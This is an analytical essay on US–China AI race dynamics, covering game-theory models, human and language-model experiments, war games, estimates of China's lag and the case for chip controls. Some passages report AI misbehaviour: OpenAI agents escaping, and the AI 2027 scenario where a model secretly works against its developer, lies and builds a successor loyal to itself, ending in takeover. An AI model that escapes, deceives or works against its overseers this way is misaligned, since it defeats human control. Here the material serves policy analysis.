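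Faster safety research reduces the incentive to race as well as the danger. If the threshold rose 0.8 steps a month instead of 0.5, racing would gain only 0.2 steps, and the two cutoffs would fall to 0.2% and 0.4%. With a hazard of 0.45%, firms that had been certain to race would now pace. But if AI is already far above the threshold, safety takes so long to catch up that the firms keep racing. This supports slowing down early, while the gap is still small.

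Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If firms can keep a new model secret for six months, a firm that goes at full speed while its rival paces would be three steps ahead before the rival noticed. The rival could then start racing as punishment, but the cheat would keep its lead. At intermediate hazards, pacing therefore lasts only if rivals discover hidden progress quickly enough. At high hazards, pacing can last however long discovery takes, and at low hazards openness doesn't help. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay.

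This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous. But their teams choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to cut, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down when they see a rival slowing down. Seeing what Chinese labs are doing would therefore help the United States stay cautious if it was ready to slow down when they did. If it planned to race regardless, it might use the same information only to decide how much safety to cut.

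Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines firms that can't restart once they have stopped. When the danger is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms can't observe each other well, each keeps going, hoping the other will stop first.

Both models are about firms that want profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results of their later paper might also apply to the United States and China. Governments differ from firms in at least two ways. They should care about the people a disaster would kill, which makes pacing easier. They also care about power over each other, so one country's gain is closer to being the other's loss. If a rival's step lowered a firm's profits by 1.9% instead of 1%, the lower cutoff in the example would fall from 0.5% to 0.05%, while the upper one would stay at 1%. The firms would gain almost nothing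 by racing together, so pacing would become possible at a much lower hazard. But racing would still be stable too, and the outcome would depend on trust over a much wider range of hazards.

### Rushing into a shared disaster

Tan is much more pessimistic and argues that even an enormous danger may not slow anyone down. Tan considers two countries that are close to deploying an AI that would let its owner dominate the other. If the AI goes wrong, both countries suffer equally, whoever built it.

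Suppose the AI is worth 60 to the winner and costs 10 to deploy. It has a 50% chance of being safe, and if it isn't, the resulting disaster does 100 in damage to each country. A country that deploys first can expect to gain 30 from the AI but lose 50 from the risk of disaster and 10 on deployment, for a net loss of 30. A country that waits while its rival deploys can expect to lose 50. Each therefore prefers to go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed.

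A disaster ten times as bad would not change this choice. A country would lose 480 by going first and 500 by waiting, so going first is still better by 20. The harm from the disaster cancels out because each country suffers it either way. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of AI values in which countries deploy at an expected loss. In the original example, that range is between 20 and 120.

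Tan emphasises that this region grows as the disaster gets worse. It grows because more of the races become bad bets for everyone. Greater danger does not cause more racing, since the lower end of the range stays at 20.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race is already under way. If so, the countries are in a trust game where trust has already failed, and we can't learn from the model whether trust could be restored.

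Tan also assumes that waiting doesn't make the rival safer. Suppose instead that a rival under less pressure would test for longer and raise its chance of success from 50% to 60%. In the example, waiting would then be better if the loss from a disaster were greater than 200, so the size of the danger would matter again.

By contrast, a country's belief that it is more careful than its rival pushes it to deploy first. If it thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, going first seems to reduce the risk for everyone. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". If a disaster would cost 100, the premium is worth 10, which covers the cost of deployment, so the country would deploy even if the AI had no other value to it. American results on safety tests give Washington some reason to think its labs are more careful. But if both countries believe this about themselves,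 at least one is wrong, and both will rush to deploy because they think it is safer.

Tan suggests that developers be held liable for unsafe deployment and that the winner share the prize. If the winner in the original example guaranteed the loser a third of the AI's value, neither would gain by going first. Tan doubts that smaller accidents would slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. OpenAI's pause after its agents escaped is weak evidence against this view, since it lasted only two weeks.

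### What people do in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race between two companies, with each participant running one of them. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them.

In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player's company one step forward, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split the points.

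The winner might then lose everything. The probability depended on how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. They also predicted that people who liked gambling would choose Unsafe more often, but found no clear sign of that.

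The rules may explain the first result, because they gave a player who wanted to choose Unsafe only once almost the same incentive in both versions. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe choice is enough to win. In the 60% version, that choice carries a 6.7% risk of losing everything and gives an expected score of about 103 points. In the 90% version, the risk is 10% and the expected score is about 99. If both players always play Safe, the score is 59.

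In analyses that the researchers hadn't planned in advance, players tended to copy their rivals. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the same analyses, players who started with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later.

The evidence about falling behind, which the paper's title refers to, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these are associations and don't prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

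People's choices also differed much less sharply between the two versions than theory predicted. The study's computer model, in which successful strategies spread through a population, predicts at its main setting that people choose Unsafe 98% of the time in the 60% version and 2% in the 90% version. Matching what people did required adding much more randomness to the model. The sharp cutoffs in the formal models are probably gradual in real life too.

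The experiment shows that people with no ideology and no particular love of risk may copy a rival's risky choices, at least in a game that rewards such choices. It is much weaker evidence of how often governments would do so. The players couldn't talk or make agreements, and they played for points. Most importantly, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt both countries.

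### What language models do

A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on the same game. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for humans.

GPT-5.4-nano came very close to the human average with 54%, but similar averages can hide different patterns of play. Most games fit one of 11 common patterns, though 13% fit none, including about half of GPT-5.4-nano's. People used all 11 patterns, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two. A thousand simulated races between copies of one model may therefore be more like one person playing repeatedly than like a thousand different people playing.

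It is also unclear whether models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. Stronger models would presumably do better, but a sensible-looking move doesn't prove that a model has followed the race.

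Small changes in the instructions could reverse a result. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, the model chose Unsafe 63% of the time in the lead and 50% in last place.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more realistic stories. In one, a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. Across 490 prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 picked the option that was best for both sides 98% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, 8% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 2%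 for Grok 4.1 Fast.

In theory, cooperation should be easier in a trust game than in a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody gains by cheating a partner who cooperates. But Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both cooperated less in trust games (70% and 31%, respectively) than in prisoner's dilemmas. Both models may have responded more to the wording of the stories than to the payoffs.

These results are poor evidence about how presidents or generals would behave. They matter more if those leaders ask models for advice, and the Pentagon's plan to use AI agents in planning campaigns suggests they will. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so a government would have to repeat the tests on whatever model it used. Two governments with different models could get opposite advice about the same crisis.

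### What happens in war games

War games include much of what the simpler experiments leave out, such as alliances, spying, elections and lies. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies competing to build AI that would transform the world. Each turn, a team chooses which research to fund and takes up to two other actions of any kind, openly or in secret, such as passing a law or stealing a rival's model. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

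In the games, the teams playing companies usually fell into a race. They told governments how much they cared about safety but often gave it low priority in private. They usually cooperated only when a government forced them to, for instance by nationalising the companies. Even when teams agreed to slow down and focus on safety, deception was common. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. When one bloc did fall behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Games that ended well almost always involved coordination between competitors.

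Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of this evidence. The same three people designed and ran the games, decided whether players' actions succeeded, and wrote the paper. They sometimes had to judge on the spot how safe a team's advanced AI was. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. The paper also doesn't count how many times each outcome occurred, so words like "often" can't be turned into probabilities.

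The players were also unusual. Thirteen of the games were played in university courses and student groups, and another five at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worried about AI. Such players may be quicker than real officials to see AI as decisive, which could make them more willing both to race and to make a deal. Unlike a real president, a student playing one has no voters or intelligence agencies, and can start a war without anyone dying.

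Experts also took part, and at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI or were training to. Their moves are useful as warnings about what a government might try. Stealing a rival's AI model was one of the most common moves, but none of the formal models above includes it. A country that cut safety to stay ahead could still lose its lead through theft and be left with a less safe AI.

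## How long a lead lasts and how much of it can be spent on safety

A country that is ahead can afford some delay for safety, but only as much as its lead allows. People often mix up three quantities when they discuss how much that is:

- **The capability gap** is how much better the leader's models are, in points on some scale.
- **The raw lead** is how many months ago the leader stood where the follower stands now.
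- **Catch-up time** is how many months the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped now.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models scored on average 8 points below the best closed ones on its index of general ability. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The open-weight models were four months behind.

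Points don't convert into months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI calculated that the best models gained about 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. The measured lag of four months suggests that the frontier has been moving faster in 2026.

Catch-up time matters most for a country that wants to slow down, and nobody can observe it, because the leader has never stopped.

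### How far behind China is

The longest record of the gap also comes from Epoch AI. Between 2023 and late 2025, every model at the top of its index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's testing centre produced a similar figure with a more careful method. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 came out about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI's scale implies that GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solved half the time.

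The tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only two months, but the estimate depends heavily on which tests are used. On one student mathematics contest, V4 scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78%. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train on them, even by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

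Moonshot's models have since narrowed the gap but not closed it. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the best public American models at one kind of programming in July, when many people in Washington still believed that China was 6 to 12 months behind. But a week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model 6 to 7 months behind in hacking.

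The newest overall estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones is also the lowest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to find when a public closed model first matched each open one. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had beaten K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

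A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when a new model comes out, so it depends on the date of measurement as well as the release date chosen. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October. Counting from that day would shorten the initial lag to 52 days. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results and measure the distance between the lines. CAISI drew such lines too, and they were also about eight months apart.

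These estimates compare models that people outside the companies can use. Raschka warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose American companies keep a new model to themselves for four months and Chinese companies for one. If the public gap were three months, the real gap would be six. So when an American company holds back a model for safety, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the American lead looks shorter than it is. An official who relied on the public figure might call for more speed even though the country had lost none of its lead.

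### Gan's model of a takeoff

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, would rather know what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese ability into a homegrown part, which rests on China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and the use of American models. If the Americans slowed down, the second part would have less to feed on.

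Gan turns this idea into mathematics, as part of a model of a takeoff, a period when AI speeds up AI research. The takeoff begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 between those points. The model has four parts:

- **Compute**, *K*, doubles every six months whether or not developers slow down. They divide it among customers, capability research and safety research.
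- **Capability** rises each month by φ(*F*) × √(*xK*). Here *x* is the share of compute that goes to capability research, and φ(*F*) is how productive researchers are with AI of that capability. φ grows tenfold during the takeoff. Because of the square root, four times as much compute only doubles the pace.
- **Safety knowledge**, *S*, builds up with time and with the compute that developers spend on safety research. It has diminishing returns too. Quadrupling safety's usual share of compute makes learning 1.5 times as fast.
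- **Hazard**, the chance per month of a catastrophe, is [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*). The first term is the danger of having models this capable in use. The second is the danger of moving on to stronger models that nobody understands yet. Safety knowledge shrinks both.

At full speed, developers spend half their compute on capability research and 5% on safety. The takeoff then lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, with three quarters of the hazard falling in the last three months. A year of safety research at the 5% level cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. A pause removes the danger of advancing to more capable models, but not the danger from models already in use.

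These numbers describe one scenario, and none of them is estimated from data. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses most of the rest.

### How long a stopped leader stays ahead

In Gan's model, the follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount each month, *a*. Diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and results, closes a fixed share of the gap each month, δ. If the leader halts, catch-up time follows in three steps:

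1. With a gap of *G*, the follower advances by *a* + δ*G* a month. As the gap closes, this speed falls towards *a*, because less and less remains to copy.
2. Let *u* be the ratio of copying to own research at the moment of the halt, or δ*G*/*a*. The follower starts at a speed of *a*(1 + *u*) and is down to *a* when it draws level.
3. The speed decays at the rate δ, and a quantity decaying at that rate takes ln(1 + *u*)/δ months to fall by a factor of 1 + *u*. That is the catch-up time.

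Suppose the follower's own research adds 1 point a month, diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap each month, and the gap starts at 29.3 points. Copying at first adds 3.9 points a month, so *u* is 3.9. Before the halt, the follower was matching the leader's pace of 4.9 points a month, so the raw lead is 29.3 ÷ 4.9, or six months. The catch-up time is ln(4.9) ÷ 0.133, or about 12 months.

| Months after the leader halts | Gap in points | Points a month from copying | Points a month from own research |
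|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.3 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 6 | 9.1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A rival spends half the time it takes to catch up on closing the last third of the gap. A country with a six-month lead might therefore be able to pause AI development for up to a year before its rival drew level.

Gan assumes a raw lead of 4 to 8 months and a catch-up time of about 12 months, both based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan then calculates what share of the follower's progress must come from the leader for both assumptions to hold. The share is 94% for a four-month lead, about 80% for a six-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured the real share for China.

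If copying supplied only half of Chinese progress, a six-month lead would give the United States a little over eight months before China caught up. If copying supplied none, it would give six months. The time would be shorter still if China also had as much compute as the United States. Gan finds that such a rival would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months.

In American politics, people who say that Chinese labs only copy usually want the United States to go faster, but if they are right, the United States has more time to be careful. Moonshot's claim that its own inventions improved K3 is more worrying for anyone who hopes for a long pause.

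If copying still supplies 80% of Chinese progress, the same arithmetic gives a catch-up time of six months for Raschka's three-month lead, again twice the raw lead. But the lead may be shorter because Chinese labs now do more of the work themselves. In that case, if diffusion closes the gap no faster than in the example, the United States could spend a little under four months on safety. CAISI's eight-month lead, with 80% of progress from copying, would give 16 months. The time the United States could spend therefore ranges from roughly four to 16 months.

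### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down is in less danger of being overtaken than one that stops, because it stays ahead as long as it advances faster than the follower could through its own research alone. In the example, the follower's research adds 1 point a month when there is nothing left to copy. If the leader cuts its speed from 4.9 points a month to 2, the follower never overtakes it. The gap settles at 7.5 points, where copying and research together also move the follower forward 2 points a month. If the leader slows to half a point a month, the follower passes it after about 16 months.

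At 2 points a month the leader stays in front indefinitely, but the time its rival would need to reach the leader's current level falls from 12 months to about five. If the leader then discovered a serious fault and had to stop completely, it would have less than half as long to fix it before the rival caught up.

In Gan's full model, in which compute grows and AI speeds up research, the leader stays ahead if it puts at least 0.86% of its compute into capability research, instead of the normal 50%. At equal capability, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full pace. Because research pace scales with the square root of research compute, the leader can match that with about 1.7% of its normal research compute. If it puts only 0.5% of its compute into capability research and a quarter into safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

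The threshold assumes that China's own research is very weak, equivalent to what American labs could do with under 2% of their compute. That assumption is hard to reconcile with K3.1 Pro. If China's research were stronger, the threshold would rise quickly. If it ran at half the leader's full pace, the leader would need to use a quarter of its normal research compute, under the same square-root relationship.

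A leader may also regain some of the lead it gives up. If the leader in the table halts for six months and then returns to full speed, the follower has less to copy than before the halt and falls behind again. By the formulas, the gap grows from 9 points when the leader resumes to about 20 six months later and 25 after a year. If the follower relied only on its own research, it would not slow down, and the leader would never recover the six months.

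### What the months could buy

If the leader in Gan's full model pauses for the entire 12 months and uses the freed compute for safety research, the chance of catastrophe anywhere falls from 80% to 29%. This assumes that the first country to finish the takeoff also ends the danger from its rival's AI, for example by using its own AI as a defense. If the rival finishes its takeoff anyway, the chance falls only from 99% to 94%, because the United States can make its own AI very safe and still be harmed by another country's.

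The leader also has to decide when to use its lead. Most of the danger comes late in the takeoff, but safety knowledge gained early reduces that danger at every later stage. Gan finds that the leader should start its pause at once if the takeoff lasts 18 months, but wait until about month 15 if it lasts 36. The pause does less good in the longer takeoff, leaving a 49% chance of catastrophe.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, shows how such a choice might look from the inside. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds evidence that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against it. A Chinese company that stole one of OpenBrain's earlier models is about two months behind. The story then splits into two endings.

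In the first ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 with some quick fixes. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, and a few years later AI kills almost everyone. In the second, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and catches the model lying. The company then goes back to safer systems whose reasoning people can read and resumes development from them. The government moves compute from other American companies to OpenBrain, helping it stay ahead.

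The difficulty of the safety problem in AI 2027 is an assumption, so the second ending can't prove that a few months are enough, but it does show what would have to go right. OpenBrain detects the fault before it has used up its lead, and it already has a rough idea of how to build a model that can't hide its reasoning. If researchers had first needed to invent that method, two months might have achieved nothing.

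By the time of the choice in the story, the takeoff has made OpenBrain's research about 50 times as fast, so two months bring roughly eight years of ordinary progress. An AI workforce could do a lot of safety research in that time. But OpenBrain has just learned that it can't trust its best AI researchers, and its human researchers still have only two months to work.

*AI 2027* comes from the AI Futures Project, which also supplied Gan's figures for the lead and the catch-up time, so the scenario and the model are not independent evidence that a short lead can greatly improve safety.

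### Ways to lengthen the lead

The United States can make its lead last longer by slowing Chinese research or by slowing diffusion. Near the six-to-12-month example, Gan calculates that a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months of catch-up time. Larger cuts in the full model add more:

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 months |
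| Own research 25% slower | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months |

Slowing China's own research by one percentage point works about as well as slowing diffusion by one percentage point. The figures in the table all start from the same gap. A policy that ran for years before any halt would also widen that gap, so the table understates what early action could do.

**Chip controls** mainly slow China's own research. US policy has both tightened and loosened since the 2022 and 2023 rules. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

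The controls also had large gaps, which Anthropic listed in May 2026. Prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The rules cover the sale of chips but not their use from abroad, so Alibaba and ByteDance could train their main models on banned chips in South-East Asian data centres, as the *Financial Times* reported. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close that gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

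**Action against distillation** slows diffusion. The White House has published a memo on distillation, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that distillation campaigns are illegal and to help American companies share what they know about them. It adds that chip controls would also help, because a lab needs a fair amount of compute to use the outputs it collects.

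The American labs then tightened their defences against distillation, which provided a rough test of how much China depends on it. From late July until late October 2026, Chinese companies released only lighter, faster models and no flagships. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026) recalls in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that many people took this gap as proof that Chinese progress had been copying all along. Then Kimi K3.1 Pro came out and did very well, which he considers the most direct counterexample.

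It is a good counterexample to the claim that Chinese labs only distil. It is weaker evidence that distillation doesn't matter, because Moonshot might have collected outputs before the defences were in place, or got around them. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) still reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of chip controls and the distillation crackdown together.

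Distillation is also only one route for diffusion. Researchers publish papers, change jobs and infer a rival's methods from what its product can do. Suppose distillation accounts for a third of diffusion and the defences stop half of it. Diffusion then falls by a sixth, and by Gan's formula a six-month lead gains about one month of room. That is useful and costs less than most ways of gaining a month, but a short lead would still be short.

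**Protecting weights** works differently, because theft happens all at once. In Gan's model, the follower gradually closes the gap with a halted leader over a year. A spy who copied the leader's best model on the first day of the halt would end the lead as soon as the model was running in China. A pause makes theft more damaging in one respect, because the stolen model stays the best in the world for as long as the pause lasts. A government that planned to use its lead for safety work would be wise to secure the weights first.

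### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's paper *2028* argues that if the United States closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped distillation, it might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028, far more than a few months. If an American lab then made a leap like Mythos Preview, China would not have anything similar until 2029 or 2030.

The argument depends on the US advantage in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimates that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry. Executives at Chinese labs say the chip shortage is a main obstacle.

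Anthropic also argues for a long lead on safety grounds. In a close race, it says, companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. A long lead would relieve that pressure and give Washington more influence in safety talks with Beijing. *Racing to the Precipice* supports the claim that a long lead relieves pressure, since a leader in its model can be more cautious when its lead is larger.

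The target is very ambitious. If the raw lead was four months in May 2026, extending it to 12 months by May 2028 would require China to make only 16 months' worth of American progress in those 24 months, or two thirds of the American pace. Extending it to 24 months would require China to make only four months' worth, or a sixth of the American pace. The largest gap that Epoch AI recorded between 2023 and late 2025 was 14 months. A 12-month lead is conceivable with a serious crackdown, but a 24-month lead would require a near-collapse in Chinese AI, and the measured lead has shrunk since May.

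Critics of the controls say they push China into making its own chips. Anthropic answers that Beijing started its big chip programmes years before the controls, and that Chinese factories still can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines or produce enough fast memory. Chinese companies' share of their home market is growing, but they could be replacing only some of the sales Nvidia lost, so this doesn't settle the dispute. Both sides may be right, because the effect of the controls could change over time. If the most dangerous period comes before 2030, controls that slow China now are worth having even if they make China stronger in 2035. If it comes later, the controls may shorten America's lead just when America wants to use it for safety.

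The controls may also make China more hostile, which would cancel some of the benefit. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a more hostile follower makes the leader less careful. If chip controls raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but the enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Nobody knows whether real controls have that effect. Beijing was already suspicious of Washington in 2022, but a policy openly meant to keep China behind gives it little reason to become less so.

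The objection that should trouble Anthropic most is that Americans may not use the extra months for safety at all. *2028* describes American labs releasing much stronger models while their lead keeps growing. Its "breathing room" is time for democracies to set rules, and the plan doesn't require anyone to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive has since asked for pacing, which at least gives the lead a purpose, but chip controls would help reckless American companies as much as careful ones.

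Even a careful company could not use the American lead for safety on its own, because several companies share that lead. Willison notes that in October 2026 Artificial Analysis gave the same score to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If the United States led China by 12 months, any one of these companies that paused for 12 months would probably fall behind the other two within weeks.

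## Weighing loss of control against losing to a rival

A country that gives up some of its lead to invest in safety makes a catastrophe less likely and a rival's victory more likely. To decide whether that is a good trade, it has to compare how bad the two outcomes would be. The usual method is to calculate expected value by multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

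### The break-even point

Suppose the United States must choose between racing and caution, with three possible outcomes. A catastrophe, such as an uncontrolled AI killing everyone, is worth 0. An American lead without a catastrophe is worth 1. A Chinese lead without a catastrophe is worth *v*. An American who doesn't mind which country leads would set *v* at 1, and one who thinks a Chinese lead would be as bad as extinction would set it at 0.

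Two probabilities also matter. One is *p*, the chance of a catastrophe, and the other is *w*, the chance that the United States leads if there is no catastrophe. Both depend on the policy, so each has a version for caution (c) and one for racing (r). Caution is better when:

(1 − p_c)(w_c + (1 − w_c)v) > (1 − p_r)(w_r + (1 − w_r)v)

To take some invented numbers, suppose racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and otherwise gives the United States a 90% chance of leading. Caution halves the risk to 10% but cuts the chance of leading to 70%. If the country could try each policy 100 times, it would expect these results:

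| Outcome | Racing | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| United States leads | 72 | 63 |
| China leads | 8 | 27 |
| Catastrophe | 20 | 10 |

Caution prevents 10 catastrophes and gives up 9 American leads, and all 19 cases become Chinese leads. It is therefore the better policy if 19 Chinese leads are worth more than 9 American ones, meaning *v* is above 9/19, or about 0.47.

The example assumes that a Chinese lead is no more likely to end in catastrophe than an American one. DeepSeek's poor results on the US government's safeguard test are a reason to doubt that. If a Chinese lead carried a 40% risk whether America raced or not, caution would reduce catastrophes only from 22 to 19, because it lets China lead more often. There would still be 9 fewer safe American leads under caution, but only 12 more safe Chinese ones, so the break-even point would rise to 9/12, or 0.75. If Chinese developers responded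 to American caution by taking more care, and their risk fell to 30%, the break-even point would drop back to 0.6.

| Change to the first example | Caution is better if *v* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Caution lowers the risk to 5% | 0.27 |
| Caution lowers the risk only to 15% | 0.71 |
| Caution leaves an 80% chance of leading | 0 |
| Caution leaves a 60% chance of leading | 0.64 |
| A Chinese lead always carries a 40% risk | 0.75 |

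The answer is most sensitive to how much risk caution removes. Near the starting numbers, changing the catastrophe risk by one percentage point moves the break-even point by about 0.045, while changing the chance of leading by one point moves it by about 0.026. An error of a few points in estimating how much of the lead a delay uses up therefore changes the answer less than an error of the same size about safety, though it still matters.

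### When a pause is in a country's own interest

The formula takes China's behaviour as given. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* makes a similar comparison, but for two countries that respond to each other. It replies to critics who say a moratorium on superintelligence can't last, because each country would gain by breaking it.

In the model, winning without a catastrophe is worth 1. Losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and more if the winner's advantage is smaller. In a catastrophe, each country loses *C*, which can be greater than 1. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses and wins won't cause one, but pausing makes it less likely to win. Two evenly matched countries each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. If only one races, its chance is about 82% under the paper's formulas.

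Each country has two thresholds for *C*. Above the lower one, it would rather pause if its rival does too. Above the higher one, it would rather pause even if its rival races. The table gives these thresholds, calculated from the paper's formulas, for a winner-takes-all race in which the leader has an 80% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

| | Level rivals | Leader | Laggard |
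|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if its rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.04 | 3.1 |
| Pauses even if its rival races | 8.9 | 2.9 | 14.8 |

A threshold of 1.6 means that going from defeat to catastrophe must be 1.6 times as bad as going from victory to defeat to justify pausing. The leader has much lower thresholds because it will probably win anyway, so racing mostly adds danger. The laggard has only a 5% chance of winning if it pauses alone, so it will do that only if it thinks catastrophe would be enormously worse than defeat.

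When rivals are level, both race if *C* is below 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. In between they are in a trust game, where either result can last. When one country is well ahead, almost no values of *C* produce a trust game. Both race if *C* is below 2.9, and both pause if it is above 3.1. In between, the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it, which the paper calls "Subversion". A clear American lead would therefore make a pause harder to start, but the pause would be easier to keep because neither country would have to trust the other.

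The figure of 3.1 applies to the laggard, so if the United States is ahead, Beijing's view of the stakes is the one that matters. On the earlier scale, where a catastrophe is worth 0 and victory 1, a figure of 3.1 corresponds to a *v* of about 0.76, so China would have to regard an American victory as about three quarters as good as its own. That seems unlikely if Beijing expects the winner to use AI to dominate the loser.

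The thresholds fall when there is less to win. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two figures for evenly matched rivals to 0.8 and 5.9. The thresholds also fall when the result of the race is harder to predict, because hurrying then improves a country's chances less. Doubling the model's uncertainty instead lowers the same two figures to 0.8 and 2.2.

The weakest assumption is that a pause removes all the risk. If a pause slowed a country just as much but removed only half the risk, the thresholds for evenly matched rivals would rise from 1.6 to 3.8 and from 8.9 to 18.7. A country would then have to fear catastrophe much more to justify a pause.

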